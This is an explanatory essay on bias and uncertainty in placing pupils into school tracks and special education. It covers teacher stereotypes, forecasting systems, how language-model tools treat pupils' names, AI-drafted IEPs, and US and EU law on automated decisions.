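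A gap like this does not show what is going on in teachers' minds. In *Revealing Stereotypes*, Alesina, Carlana and colleagues (2024) tried to measure that directly in Italian middle schools. They gave 1,384 teachers an Implicit Association Test, in which the teachers sorted names, such as Fatima and Francesca, and adjectives, such as smart and lazy, on a screen as fast as they could. Teachers who were slower when immigrant names shared a side of the screen with the positive adjectives were scored as having a negative stereotype. By this measure, about two-thirds of the teachers had a moderate to severe negative stereotype.

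Teachers gave immigrant pupils grades about 0.1 points lower than Italian pupils with the same score on an anonymously marked national test, a small gap on a scale from 3 to 10. The gap was three times as large among high-scoring pupils as among low-scoring ones. Among high scorers, it was wider for teachers with stronger stereotypes.

The researchers then offered the teachers in 65 of the schools their own test results by email. The email arrived just before teachers set mid-year grades in half the schools, chosen at random, and just after in the other half. The early email narrowed the grade gap between Italian and immigrant pupils by 0.35 points. Teachers gave immigrant pupils about 0.2 points more and Italian pupils about 0.15 points less, and they failed fewer immigrant pupils.

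This is strong evidence that teachers can change how they treat a group once they learn about their own stereotypes. It does not show that the new grades were fairer, because Italian pupils do not take the national test mid-year, so the researchers had nothing to compare the grades with. The 2018 version of *Revealing Stereotypes* warns that such feedback may also change the behaviour of teachers who were not acting in a biased way.

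A second experiment suggests that this can happen. In it, 179 teachers marked ten short tests that had been randomly given Italian or immigrant names. All the teachers had received a general warning about bias, and half had also learned their own score. The estimates imply that teachers who had no measured stereotype and got only the warning gave 0.42 points more to an answer under an immigrant name than to one of the same quality under an Italian name. Learning their score made no difference on average, but it helped teachers with the strongest stereotypes.

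The Implicit Association Test is also imprecise. Teachers in the first experiment took it twice, once with boys' names and once with girls', and their two scores correlated at only 0.28. Both experiments concerned grades, but Alesina and colleagues cite research in which teachers with stronger stereotypes more often recommended vocational tracks to immigrant pupils.

Teachers can also disadvantage a child by never recommending them. Until 2005, according to NBER's *Who Gets into Gifted and Talented Education Programs?* (2015), Broward County, a large school district in Florida, chose pupils for its gifted programme from those whom parents and teachers had recommended, using IQ scores and further evaluation to narrow the field. The district then began screening every child instead.

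*Can Universal Screening Increase the Representation of Low Income and Minority Students* (Card and Giuliano, 2015) found that the shares of poorer and minority pupils entering the programme rose sharply, although the district had not changed its standards. The old system had systematically missed Black and Hispanic pupils, poorer pupils, pupils still learning English, and girls. Parents also made referrals, so teachers were not responsible for all the omissions.

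The district suspended the screening in 2010 to save money. Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, which reproduces part of an article by the economist Susan Dynarski, reports that the disparities returned to their earlier size. The screening had identified children for the district to look at more closely, including those whom adults were most likely to overlook, but it never overrode anybody's judgement.

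### How noisy test scores exaggerate bias

The luck in any test score can make teachers look more biased than they are. Suppose that pupils from better-off families average 60 on a test and pupils from poorer families average 50, and that one child from each group scores 58. Suppose also that the test has a reliability of 0.8, which means that 80 per cent of the variation in scores within each group reflects real differences in ability. The best estimate of a child's real level is then:

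estimated level = group average + reliability × (score − group average)

| | Better-off child | Poorer child |
|---|---|---|
| Group average | 60 | 50 |
| Score on the day | 58 | 58 |
| Estimated level | 58.4 | 56.4 |

When a poorer child and a better-off child both score 58, the poorer child's score is well above the average for poorer children, and good luck is more likely to be part of the reason. Across many such pairs, a teacher who judged every child's real level perfectly would rate the better-off children about two points higher. A researcher who saw only the equal scores would conclude that the teacher favoured the better-off children.

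*Teacher bias or measurement error?* estimates the size of this effect from the records of 148,019 Dutch pupils. Among pupils with the same test score, those whose parents earned one standard deviation more (very roughly €38,000 a year) were 2.8 percentage points more likely to get a recommendation for the college track or higher. The researchers show that this apparent gap has two parts:

apparent gap = real gap + effect of ability on recommendations × link between income and ability × (1 − reliability)

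With their estimates, the second part is 0.433 × 0.229 × 0.12, or 1.2 percentage points, which leaves a real gap of 1.6 points. The test's reliability was 0.88, which is high by the usual standards, but measurement error still produced more than two-fifths of the apparent gap. Another method used each pupil's earlier results, going back to second grade, to estimate how closely the pupil's scores would agree on two tests taken one right after the other. It gave a reliability of 0.90 and a real gap of 1.8 points. Across all the methods, measurement error explained 35 to 43 per cent of the apparent gap.

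More than half of the gap therefore remains. Some of it may be bias, and some may reflect motivation and classroom behaviour, which Dutch teachers are supposed to consider. The researchers say that most earlier work on teacher bias ignored measurement error. They add that the few studies of teachers' grading that corrected for it, in Brazil and the United States, found much smaller gaps or gaps in the opposite direction. The studies in Batruch's review are probably right that poorer pupils get lower recommendations, but they probably overstate the difference.

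A placement system designed only for accuracy would use family income as this calculation does, and give the poorer of two children with the same score a lower forecast. Its forecasts would be slightly better on average, but most parents would call this discrimination. If Sam's family were poor, Sam would get a lower forecast because of how other poor children had done.

### What changed when Wake County used a forecast

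Wake County adopted its forecast because officials worried that teachers and counsellors were judging pupils partly by race and income. *Middle School Math Acceleration and Equitable Access to 8th Grade Algebra* (Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) compared pupils in the same school who had the same predicted chance of passing algebra. The table shows how much less of middle school the disadvantaged groups spent in the faster mathematics sequence.

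| Group | Entered sixth grade in 2008–09 | Entered in 2011–12 or 2012–13 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income pupils | 10.5 points less | 2 to 3 points less |
| Black and Hispanic pupils | 7.4 points less | 1 to 2 points less, which could be chance |

Among low-income pupils who met the 70 per cent standard, the share in the faster sequence rose from 40 per cent to nearly 90 per cent. The share roughly doubled among qualified Black and Hispanic pupils. These results come from real placements across a whole district and are the best available evidence that a forecast can treat children more equally than educators' discretion does.

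However, as well as changing who decided placements, the rule raised the share of all middle-school pupils in the faster sequence from just over 40 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. When almost every qualified pupil gets a place, there is little room for a gap between them. Teachers might also have narrowed the gap if they had been told to fill that many places. Some of the original 10.5 points may also have been measurement error, as in the Dutch case.

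The rule gave low-income and better-off pupils a fairer chance of entering the faster courses, but large differences remained in who took them, because fewer low-income pupils met the standard. Dougherty and colleagues found that, in the first two year groups under the rule, low-income pupils made up 30 per cent of the seventh-graders in the faster course and 66 per cent of the rest. In their later study, pupils whom the cut-off had moved up mostly earned Cs and Ds. Among better-off pupils, starting in the faster course added more than 40 percentage points to the share who reached precalculus by eleventh grade, but it made almost no difference among low-income pupils.

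A deeper problem is that the comparison uses the forecast itself to decide which pupils are equally able. If state tests understate what poorer children can do, a district that always follows the forecast will show no gap between pupils with equal forecasts but will still hold capable children back.

### Larry P. v. Riles

A federal court in California considered that possibility in the 1970s. Schools in San Francisco had used IQ tests to help place Black children in classes for pupils they called "educable mentally retarded". These classes taught basic skills and seldom led back to ordinary schooling. Parents sued in 1971, in *Larry P. v. Riles*.

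Black psychologists gave the children the same tests again. They put each child at ease, reworded some questions in more familiar words, and gave credit for unconventional answers that showed sound reasoning. The children scored well above the cut-off of 75. The schools had applied the same test and cut-off to everyone, yet the result depended on who gave the test and how.

In 1979 Judge Robert Peckham ruled that California could not use IQ tests to place Black children in these classes without the court's permission. He noted that the tests' designers had adjusted the questions so that boys and girls would have similar average scores, but had not done the same for race. The designers had therefore chosen which group differences to accept as real.

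Another federal judge, John Grady, reached a different conclusion a year later in *PASE v. Hannon*, a Chicago case. He read the questions on the same kinds of test, found only a handful that seemed biased, and allowed schools to keep using the tests alongside other evidence. Reading the questions is a weak check, though, because a question can look harmless and still be harder for one group than for equally able members of another.

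California's figures also give little support to the idea that educators place students more fairly without IQ tests. In the late 1960s, Black children were about 9 per cent of the state's pupils and 27 per cent of those in the special classes. The state stopped using IQ tests for these placements in 1975. In 1976–77, Black children still made up about a quarter of the classes, although some had been there since before the change. Far fewer pupils were in the classes by then, but educators who decided without IQ scores produced nearly the same racial imbalance.

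### How past records carry bias into a system

A placement system learns from records that people created, so it can pick up their bias against immigrants or poor children even though it has no feelings about either group. How that bias gets in depends on what developers train the system to predict.

| What the system predicts | How past bias can enter |
|---|---|
| Where teachers placed similar pupils | The system copies any preference the teachers had. |
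| Teachers' grades | A group that teachers marked down looks less able. |
| Completion of a track | A group that got less help looks less suited to the track. |
| A standardised exam | Any unfairness in the exam becomes part of the forecast. |

The first row describes the most dangerous case. A formula fitted to a teacher's own judgements removes day-to-day inconsistency but keeps any consistent pattern, including a habit of rating poorer children lower. The second row would apply to a system trained on Italian teachers' grades, which would learn the penalty that Alesina and colleagues found. Wake County's forecast belongs to the last row, which may be one reason it did comparatively well.

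Leaving income or race out of the records does not solve the problem, because other facts correlate with them. Suppose 200 pupils have identical marks and live in two neighbourhoods. In the past, 50 per cent of poorer pupils with these marks completed the higher track, compared with 70 per cent of better-off pupils, because the latter could pay for tutors. The school requires a forecast of at least 60 per cent for entry to the higher track.

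| | Hillside | Parkside |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer pupils | 80 | 20 |
| Better-off pupils | 20 | 80 |
| Past completion rate | 54% | 66% |

A system that uses each family's income keeps out all 100 poorer pupils. If the developers delete income but leave the neighbourhood in, the system gives everyone in Hillside 54 per cent and everyone in Parkside 66 per cent. It still keeps out 80 of the 100 poorer pupils, along with 20 better-off pupils who live near them. Deleting the neighbourhood would help, but the primary school a child attended, the number of times the family has moved and even the vocabulary in an essay can carry some of the same information.

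Ignoring which group students belong to can also make a system less fair to that group. In the New York experiment, the placement test ranked Black students well below white students who were equally likely to pass college mathematics. An equation that used only the test would have repeated this mistake, while one that also included race could have corrected it. Whether a school may lawfully use race this way is a separate question.

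People on both sides make more confident claims about bias in educational software than the research supports. In a chapter for the OECD, the education researcher Ryan Baker says there is clear evidence that current educational technologies further disadvantage already disadvantaged groups. He also says nearly all the research comes from the United States and the full extent of the problem is unknown.

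### When accurate forecasts make unequal mistakes

In *Inside the Black Box* (2024), Denisa Gándara, Hadis Anahideh and colleagues tested several common prediction methods on a national survey of about 15,000 American students. The methods predicted whether each student would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of finishing high school. None was a language model, and nobody used the forecasts to make decisions about these students.

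| Group | Graduates whom the methods predicted would fail | Non-graduates whom the methods predicted would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 21% | 28% |
| Black | 19% | 33% |
| White | 12% | 65% |
| Asian | 6% | 73% |

If a college had used these forecasts for admission, it would have turned away a larger share of the Black and Hispanic students who would have graduated. It would also have admitted a much larger share of the White and Asian students who would not have graduated. The researchers tried several techniques for reducing these disparities, but the techniques generally did not remove them.

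Errors can follow this pattern even when a forecast means the same thing for every group, so the pattern does not by itself show that the methods were biased. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives every pupil a forecast of either 80 or 40 per cent, and the school places those with 80 per cent in the higher track.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils with an 80% forecast | 70 | 30 |
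| Pupils with a 40% forecast | 30 | 70 |
| Would complete the higher track | 68 | 52 |
| Of these, kept out | 12 (18%) | 28 (54%) |
| Would not complete it | 32 | 48 |
| Of these, let in | 14 (44%) | 6 (13%) |

A capable pupil in Group B is three times as likely to be kept out as a capable pupil in Group A, even though pupils with the same forecast have the same chance of success in either group. If the share of pupils who succeed differs between the groups, no system or teacher who predicts imperfectly can make the same forecast carry the same chance of success in both groups and also make each kind of mistake equally often in both. The two kinds of mistake are keeping out pupils who would succeed and admitting pupils who would not.

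So "equally able" can reasonably refer either to children whose records look equally promising or to children who would in fact succeed. The system in the table gives equal treatment to children who are equal in the first sense, but not to those who are equal in the second. A school could admit more of Group B's capable pupils by lowering the group's cut-off, but pupils with the same forecast would then get different placements. Extra information that better distinguishes capable pupils from others would reduce both problems, and in Group B that might be something a teacher has noticed.

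### Language models and pupils' names

A child's name can affect the output of a system that works with text, even if the school's records contain nothing about race. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews children's technology, tested this in a 2025 risk assessment of AI teacher assistants, which are chatbot-based tools that write lesson plans and other documents for teachers. Its researchers asked two of them, MagicSchool and Google's Gemini, for plans to help a pupil with behaviour problems, using 50 names common among white Americans and 50 common among Black Americans.

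The plans for pupils with the second set of names tended to be more punitive and less supportive. A teacher would have had little chance of noticing, because each plan looked reasonable alone and the pattern appeared only when the researchers compared many plans. Both companies said they could not reproduce the results. A language model's answers vary from one request to the next, so a fair check must use the exact wording of the requests and repeat them many times.

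The tools were writing behaviour plans, not choosing tracks, so the test does not show that a chatbot would place Black pupils lower. The test is still a good reason to leave out a child's name when asking a chatbot for advice about placement. Leaving out the name would not remove every source of bias, because a teacher's description of the child may carry the same stereotypes, and the chatbot could not detect that they were wrong.

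### Finding and correcting the errors

Suppose half of a district's 200 teachers treat poorer pupils fairly and the other half underestimate their chances by ten percentage points. A system that underestimates every poorer pupil's chances by five points has the same average bias. With the teachers, a poorer pupil has an even chance of fair treatment and may get a fairer teacher the following year. The system underestimates every poorer pupil in the district, so moving to another school there does not help. But with the system, a child's treatment does not depend on their classroom, and a bias in one formula is far easier to find than the same average bias spread over 100 teachers.

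Bias is easier to detect in a system than in a teacher because the system makes many more recommendations. Suppose a teacher or a system recommends the higher track for 50 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another that is equally able. Detecting that difference reliably takes roughly 400 pupils from each group. A teacher with 25 pupils a year, half from each group, would need about 32 years. A system that makes recommendations for 10,000 pupils a year supplies enough cases in its first year. Alesina and colleagues found a clear link between individual teachers' stereotypes and their grading only after a statistical correction for how few pupils each teacher had.

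A district can also run the same record through a system twice, changing only the name or the neighbourhood, and see whether the recommendation changes. Researchers can run a similar test on a group of teachers using invented pupils, but they can't find out what Sam's teacher would have recommended if Sam had had a different name.

Once someone has found a fault in a system, its developers can fix it quickly by changing a weight or dropping a misleading test, and every school gets the new version at once. Teachers need persuading one at a time and may correct too much or too little. A University of Zurich fact sheet from the Jacobs Center, based on Batruch's review, suggests making teachers account for their recommendations and putting more effort into supporting pupils than into sorting them.

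Some faults in a system are harder to fix, as Gándara and her colleagues found when their corrections failed. Somebody also has to look for the faults, and a company that sells a system has little reason to disclose them. A district can compare forecasts with later results for each group, even when the model is secret, as in Wake County. In Wisconsin, such a comparison showed that the dropout scores underestimated White pupils more than others.

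## Children with disabilities and other unusual cases

Checking a placement system for bias against a group can require data on about 400 pupils from that group, and some children don't belong to a group that large. Amira, a hypothetical nine-year-old, has hearing loss, started learning in a new language last year and lives with foster parents. Her school must choose between an ordinary class with extra support and a special class. Her teachers favour the ordinary class, but the placement system estimates that she has a 40 per cent chance of doing well there and recommends the special class.

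### How 100,000 records become five

Suppose the case database contains 100,000 past pupils. One in 100 had hearing loss, one in 20 of those had recently changed language, and one in ten of those lived with foster parents. Suppose also that 60 per cent of pupils did well, both in the full database and in each of these smaller groups. The last column shows the range of true success rates that would fit the records reasonably well (a 95 per cent confidence interval).

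| Pupils who match Amira on | Records left | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100,000 | 59.7–60.3% |
| Hearing loss | 1,000 | 57–63% |
| Hearing loss and new language | 50 | 45–74% |
| Hearing loss, new language and foster care | 5 | 15–95% |

Those five pupils are also split between two placements. If two of the three in ordinary classes did well, and one of the two in special classes did, the ordinary class looks better, by 67 to 50 per cent. If only one of the three had done well, the special class would look better, by 50 to 33 per cent. If the school also matches on the severity of the hearing loss, it may have one record left, or none.

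At the same rates, finding 400 pupils like Amira would take eight million records. A district could add older records, but those pupils had older hearing aids and different support. Many districts also start with far fewer than 100,000 records. Roddenberry's doctoral dissertation (2025) compared several statistical and machine-learning models that predicted on-time graduation in a South Georgia school district. Three year groups contained 425 students with disabilities of every kind. If one in 20 of those students had changed language, and one in ten of that group lived in foster care, only about two students would fit both descriptions.

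Matching handles other unusual children no better. A newly arrived refugee may have no marks to compare with past cases. A very gifted child may get the top score on every test, so the scores don't show how far ahead the child is.

### Choosing the comparison group

The school can avoid tiny numbers by comparing Amira with a broader group, but she belongs to several. Suppose 80 per cent of all past pupils did well in ordinary classes, and these groups did worse:

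| Group | Did well in an ordinary class |
|---|---|
| Pupils with hearing loss | 60% |
| Pupils who had recently changed language | 75% |
| Pupils in foster care | 65% |

All three figures are correct for their groups, but with a cut-off of 70 per cent, only the second would put Amira in the ordinary class. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that researchers can measure the average result in a large group but not one person's probability. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) describes the same difficulty in medicine, where valid methods that use different risk factors can give one patient very different risks.

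*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this isn't really a problem, because people can choose a method that is well calibrated for the groups they care about. This is a good answer for pupils with hearing loss in general, since the district can check the forecasts against 1,000 results. It doesn't help much with Amira, because the group most like her has only five members, too few to show whether any method is well calibrated.

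Somebody therefore has to decide which of Amira's characteristics matter. A specialist might argue that her hearing loss and new language should be considered together, because a child who misses part of a word needs to know the language well to guess the rest. The specialist might also think her foster home is stable enough to leave out, and leaving it out would bring the comparison group back up to 50. The argument depends on knowledge of how children learn to understand speech, which outcome records don't contain.

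### Why a forecast can look more certain than it is

The system's 40 per cent is lower than the success rate of any of Amira's three groups. It comes from a formula that starts at the general rate and subtracts something for each disadvantage:

80 − 20 (hearing loss) − 5 (new language) − 15 (foster care) = 40 per cent

The weights in the formula come almost entirely from pupils with only one of the three characteristics, and the formula adds the disadvantages together. Amira's real chance could be 20 per cent if hearing loss makes a new language much harder to learn, or 60 per cent if the same small-group teaching helps with both.

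The system might still report a margin of error of only four points. Such a margin usually reflects how precisely the records determine the weights, and the records of 1,000 pupils with hearing loss determine one of them quite well. It doesn't allow for the possibility that adding the weights is wrong for Amira. Checking the system's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either. If the formula was wrong about all five pupils like her, replacing it with one that was right about all five would improve accuracy across the database by only 0.005 percentage points.

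Equally accurate models can disagree about the same person, which computer scientists call predictive multiplicity. According to *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024), limited data always leave room for several such models. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) adds that the problem extends to estimates of how much a treatment helps different groups, the kind a school needs to choose between two placements.

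The same paper describes ways to measure how much the models differ. A district could ask its supplier to build 20 equally accurate models and report the range of their forecasts. If the forecasts ranged from 66 to 73 per cent for Sam and from 20 to 60 per cent for Amira, the school would know not to treat Amira's forecast as a recommendation. A narrow range would be less informative, because all 20 models might make the same mistake.

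### What specialists have seen

Educators also have little experience of children like Amira. A teacher who has taught 25 pupils a year for 20 years has met about five with hearing loss, and probably none who shared her other circumstances. A specialist who has worked with 300 children with hearing loss has met one or two like her, which is still fewer than the five in the records.

Many schools also can't find a specialist. In 2024–25, 45 US states reported shortages of special education teachers, according to NPR's *Overworked and understaffed*, and staff turnover is worse in schools that mainly serve low-income students. A family could reasonably prefer a system built on the cases of 1,000 children with hearing loss if the only alternative is a substitute teacher who has never taught such a child.

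A specialist has other advantages, though. She can test how well Amira follows speech in a noisy room, move her to the front or try a different hearing aid, and see within days whether it helps. She can also draw on general research on hearing loss, even if she has met few children like Amira. A database would probably be most useful to her if it let her read the five cases, with names removed, instead of averaging them. She might notice that the two children who did badly had no working hearing aid, which would make them a poor comparison.

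### Personality and need as data

Recording more about each child seems likely to improve the match. Questionnaires can score traits such as persistence, and a school's behaviour log can show whether a child's difficulties are getting worse. Both preserve impressions that would otherwise be lost when a teacher leaves.

Behaviour ratings and logs can mislead. Amira may seem withdrawn in a noisy classroom and talk constantly at home, so her rating depends on who fills in the form. A high score for inattention may mean only that she can't hear the teacher. Behaviour logs contain what adults chose to write down. If two pupils each interrupt ten times a week, but one teacher records one interruption and the other records five, the second pupil looks five times as disruptive.

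Language models can also add traits that nobody observed. *Schools Using AI Large Language Models to Meet Special Needs of Students* (Foo Law Lab, 2025) describes a Georgetown University team's tests of demonstration versions of two commercial IEP generators, MagicSchool and Playground IEP. When the team described pupils with autism, MagicSchool's plans included social communication problems, sensory problems and difficulty with transitions, none of which the team had mentioned. Many autistic children have these difficulties, but the tool presented them as facts about a particular child. Someone reading the plan later could easily assume that a teacher had observed them.

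The facts that make a comparison more relevant also make a child easier to identify. A neighbour who knew Amira's three circumstances could probably find her record without her name. In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties organisation, 60 per cent of students with an IEP or similar plan were concerned about student privacy, compared with 42 per cent of other students. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) also reports that 23 per cent of teachers said their school had had a large data breach in the past year. The figure was 28 per cent among teachers who used AI in many ways and 18 per cent among those who used it in few ways or not at all. This doesn't show that AI caused the breaches, since schools with more technology of every kind may have more breaches.

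Districts could pool their records to find more children like Amira, but a single breach would then expose more families. Keeping the data local reduces this risk. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes a Taiwanese tool that drafts IEPs from parent–teacher interviews. Its developers chose a small model that they could train locally to reduce the risk. They also list the scarcity of special education data among their main difficulties.

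### AI tools for IEPs

Most reported uses of AI in special education concern paperwork. In the CDT survey, 57 per cent of 275 special education teachers said they had used AI in 2024–25 to help with IEPs or 504 plans, which set out adjustments for students with disabilities under another US law. A year earlier, 39 per cent of 378 had said so. The rise is too large to be chance, but some of it may come from a change in wording, because CDT first asked about "ChatGPT or another generative AI platform" and then about AI in general.

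The growth may not have continued. Education Week's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026) reports that 61 per cent of teachers of all kinds used AI in class in 2025 and 62 per cent in 2026, although it also cites a survey that found a sharp rise in AI use for teaching mathematics.

*Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns* (Blad, 2025) breaks down the CDT figures. Thirty-one per cent of the special education teachers used AI to find trends in a student's progress, 30 per cent to summarise plans and 28 per cent to help choose accommodations, such as extra time in tests. Fifteen per cent had it write whole plans, up from 8 per cent. Choosing accommodations comes closest to a placement decision, because it affects what help the child gets.

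The school district of Mesquite, Texas, which has about 38,000 students, does not let its AI tool make such choices. *How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time* (Peetz Stephens, 2026) reports that the tool gathers data from several school systems and flags falling attendance, subjects in which a child is struggling, and sections of the IEP that a teacher has left blank. The district's head of special education says the tool does not dictate what help a student needs. Teachers report that preparing an IEP now takes about 45 minutes instead of up to three hours.

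This division of work suits unusual children, because the tool describes each child's own record and doesn't have to find similar children. The tool can still influence the decision, since a team may spend its meeting on the trends the software flagged and overlook something that no system records. Mesquite did not separately notify families when it introduced the tool. Amelia Vance, who heads a student privacy non-profit, told Peetz Stephens that she would lean towards telling families and letting them opt out.

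Danielle Waterfield of the University of Virginia and Olivia Coleman of the University of Central Florida compared the quality of IEP goals written with and without AI. Edutopia's *Staying Human While Using AI for IEPs* (2026) reports that 56 special education teachers in 22 states wrote goals from a student's profile, then used ChatGPT to draft goals from the same information. Ratings on six qualities, including clarity and measurability, showed no statistically significant difference, though a study of this size could easily have missed a small one. The AI-assisted goals took much less time, even including the teachers' review and changes.

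A smaller trial found a clear advantage for AI. *Enhancing IEP Goal Development for Preschoolers with Autism* (2024) randomly assigned 30 teachers to work with or without ChatGPT and gave both groups written guidelines. Government Technology's *AI for IEPs* reports that the ChatGPT group scored from 9.1 to 10 and the other group from 5.5 to 9.2.

None of this is evidence that a child is in the right class. Suppose Amira's plan states that by June she will follow three-step spoken instructions in four out of five attempts. The goal would score well because it is clear and measurable and has a deadline, but it would score just as well if she were in the special class when she should be in the ordinary one. It might even be the wrong goal, if she already follows such instructions whenever the room is quiet.

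The target of four out of five also looks like a default. Foo Law Lab found that the vast majority of plans from both generators set the target at 80 per cent, whatever the child's needs. Teachers repeat themselves too. Coleman told Blad that among 1,100 IEPs written before AI tools were common, she could often tell which ones came from the same teacher by their repeated phrases and goals.

The generators were less consistent about other things. The Georgetown team repeated many of its prompts and never got the same plan twice. For a ten-year-old Jewish pupil with attention difficulties, one plan offered a quiet space for prayer, while another instead prescribed a monthly cultural and religious discussion group. The help a child receives could therefore depend on which plan the teacher gets.

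A narrower question can reduce the variation. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) asked language models to act as school counsellors and answer with a single letter. One model answered the same questions five times, and its answers were highly consistent, with a reliability of 0.89, though it could still give the same wrong answer about Amira every time.

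### Software that identifies disabilities

A school has to recognise that a child needs provision before it can choose it. *Identification and Classification of Learning Disabilities Using Machine Learning Approaches* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a meta-analysis of 41 studies and 331 models that used evidence such as handwriting, eye movements, spelling and brain scans. Average accuracy ranged from 75 to 88 per cent across methods, but results varied widely even among the best ones.

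Those percentages are less impressive when a disability is uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pupils have a learning disability, and the software correctly classifies 80 per cent of the pupils who have one and 80 per cent of those who don't.

| | Has a learning disability | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 760 |

Only 40 of the 230 flagged pupils, or 17 per cent, have a learning disability. Software that flagged nobody would be 95 per cent accurate but would miss every pupil who has one. The meta-analysis also calls for more testing on outside data.

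Failing to identify a child who needs special education can hold back their learning. Coffey, Goodman and colleagues (2026) followed pupils in Massachusetts, Indiana and Connecticut before and after they entered special education. Their scores had been falling but rose after they entered, and within three years were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations higher than the earlier trend implied. The study measured the effect of individual support, not of separate classes, so it doesn't favour either of Amira's placements. The gains are a good reason to use software to find children whom teachers have overlooked, as universal screening did for gifted pupils in Broward County. However, 190 false alarms would take up a lot of specialists' time, and a flag should lead to an assessment, not directly to a placement.

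A child's assessment may not settle what support the child should get. Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, compared 18 physicians and 17 psychologists with seven language models. The experts and the models rated how well patients with neurodevelopmental disorders functioned and decided who was eligible for support. The ratings were not significantly related to the decisions in either group. The models' self-ratings of intellectual humility were higher than the experts', but were unrelated to how consistent the models were.

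With so few participants, the study could have missed a weak relationship. Two people who function equally well may also reasonably get different support, for instance if only one has help at home. A school team could make its decisions easier to check by writing down, before it discusses a child, which needs would justify which kind of support.

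## What the law requires and who answers for a wrong placement

If Amira's school were in the United States and put her in the special class only because the forecast was 40 per cent, the school would break federal law, even if the forecast was accurate. Sam's school would have more freedom there, because the strictest American rules protect only children with disabilities. European Union law restricts automated decisions about anyone.

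### Special education in the United States

The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA) requires schools to write IEPs. About 8 million Americans aged 3 to 21 qualified for special education in 2024, according to figures that Peetz Stephens cites. The eCFR's *Least Restrictive Environment (LRE)*, part of the US government's online edition of federal regulations, requires a group to decide each student's placement. The group must include the parents and people who understand the child, the evaluation results and the available placements.

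A binding placement system would clearly break this rule. Using the system for advice is probably lawful, because the group may look at a forecast and agree with it. A default with exceptions is riskier. If a district told the group to accept the forecast unless it could prove the forecast wrong, a parent could argue that the group no longer made the decision.

The forecast also doesn't address the legal test, under which a school may move a child out of ordinary classes only if she can't be taught there satisfactorily even with extra aids and services. Amira's 40 per cent is based on past pupils, who had whatever help their schools happened to give them. If her school could provide a better microphone system, it would have to consider how she would do with it.

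Under the rules in the eCFR's *Evaluations and Reevaluations*, a school may not use any single measure as the sole criterion for deciding whether a child has a disability or what programme she needs. A company could argue that its forecast is not a single measure, since Wisconsin's dropout score, for instance, combined more than 40 facts. The rules don't mention prediction software, so the argument might succeed. Other requirements would still cause trouble for Amira's forecast:

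| What the school must do | Problem with Amira's forecast |
|---|---|
| Carefully consider several kinds of information, including what parents and teachers recommend | If the forecast takes effect regardless, their views can't change anything. |
| Use an assessment only for purposes for which it is valid and reliable | Five past pupils like Amira are too few to show this. |
| Make sure a test measures what a child knows, not her hearing loss | Her recorded scores may come from tests she couldn't hear properly. |
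| Test the child in her own language unless that is clearly not feasible | She may have taken the tests in a language she had just started learning. |

The law also bars a school from deciding that a child has a disability mainly because the child's English is limited. Software could easily make that mistake with a child whose low scores come mostly from still learning English.

### How parents can challenge the result

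The eCFR's *Procedural Safeguards Due Process Procedures for Parents and Children* gives parents several ways to question a placement:

1. Before the school changes a placement, or refuses to change one, it must explain its reasons in writing. It must list every assessment, record and report it relied on, and the options it rejected.
2. The parents can inspect all the education records concerning the placement.
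3. If they disagree with the school's evaluation, they can ask for an independent one at public expense. The school must either provide it or defend its own evaluation at a hearing. It may ask why the parents object, but can't insist on an answer.
4. They can file a formal complaint, usually within two years. The school must then meet them within 15 days and bring somebody with the power to make decisions. If the dispute remains unresolved after 30 days, a hearing can follow.

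A school that relied on the forecast would therefore have to list it in the notice and explain it in ordinary language. Saying only that the computer gave Amira 40 per cent would hardly count as an explanation. The parents would still find it hard to examine the system, because the independent examiner evaluates the child, not the software, and the right to inspect a child's records may not cover a company's secret formula. They might do better to show that Amira copes well in an ordinary class.

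AI-written plans can create legal problems too. The generators that Foo Law Lab tested usually set targets at 80 per cent. If a school gives every child that target, parents could use it as evidence that nobody had considered their child's needs. Arundel (2026), in *What is AI's role in the special education dispute resolution process?*, reports that special education complaints are increasing and that some experts wonder whether AI is helping families to write them, although the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In July 2026 a federally funded centre for resolving special education disputes published a guide for parents on using AI.

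IDEA gives none of these rights to American pupils without a disability, and Sam would be one of them. Sam's family would depend largely on state and local rules, like Wake County's guidelines.

### When a forecast counts as the decision in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans fully automated decisions that use personal data and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, according to a summary in the National Law Review, a legal news site. Placing Sam in a six-year track would almost certainly count as significant. The ban has exceptions for explicit consent, for decisions necessary for a contract, and for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

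A 2023 case about credit scores makes it much less safe for a school to rely on a teacher's approval of each recommendation to avoid the ban. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to banks. It argued that it made no decisions, because the banks decided whether to lend.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, disagreed. It ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if clients such as banks give it a determining role, according to its press release on the case, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). It left a German court to check whether German law contained a valid exception.

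Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges' warning that people would lose legal protection if only the bank's action could count as the decision. A bank could then say that a member of its staff had made the decision, and SCHUFA could say it had only supplied a number. The judges also noted that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

A school and the company that supplies its placement system are in a similar position. If a district follows the system's recommendation for 990 of 1,000 pupils, the recommendation may well count as the decision in law, even if a teacher signed all 1,000 forms. That would be harder to argue if educators made exceptions for 200 pupils. The court did not set a percentage, so the exact threshold is unknown.

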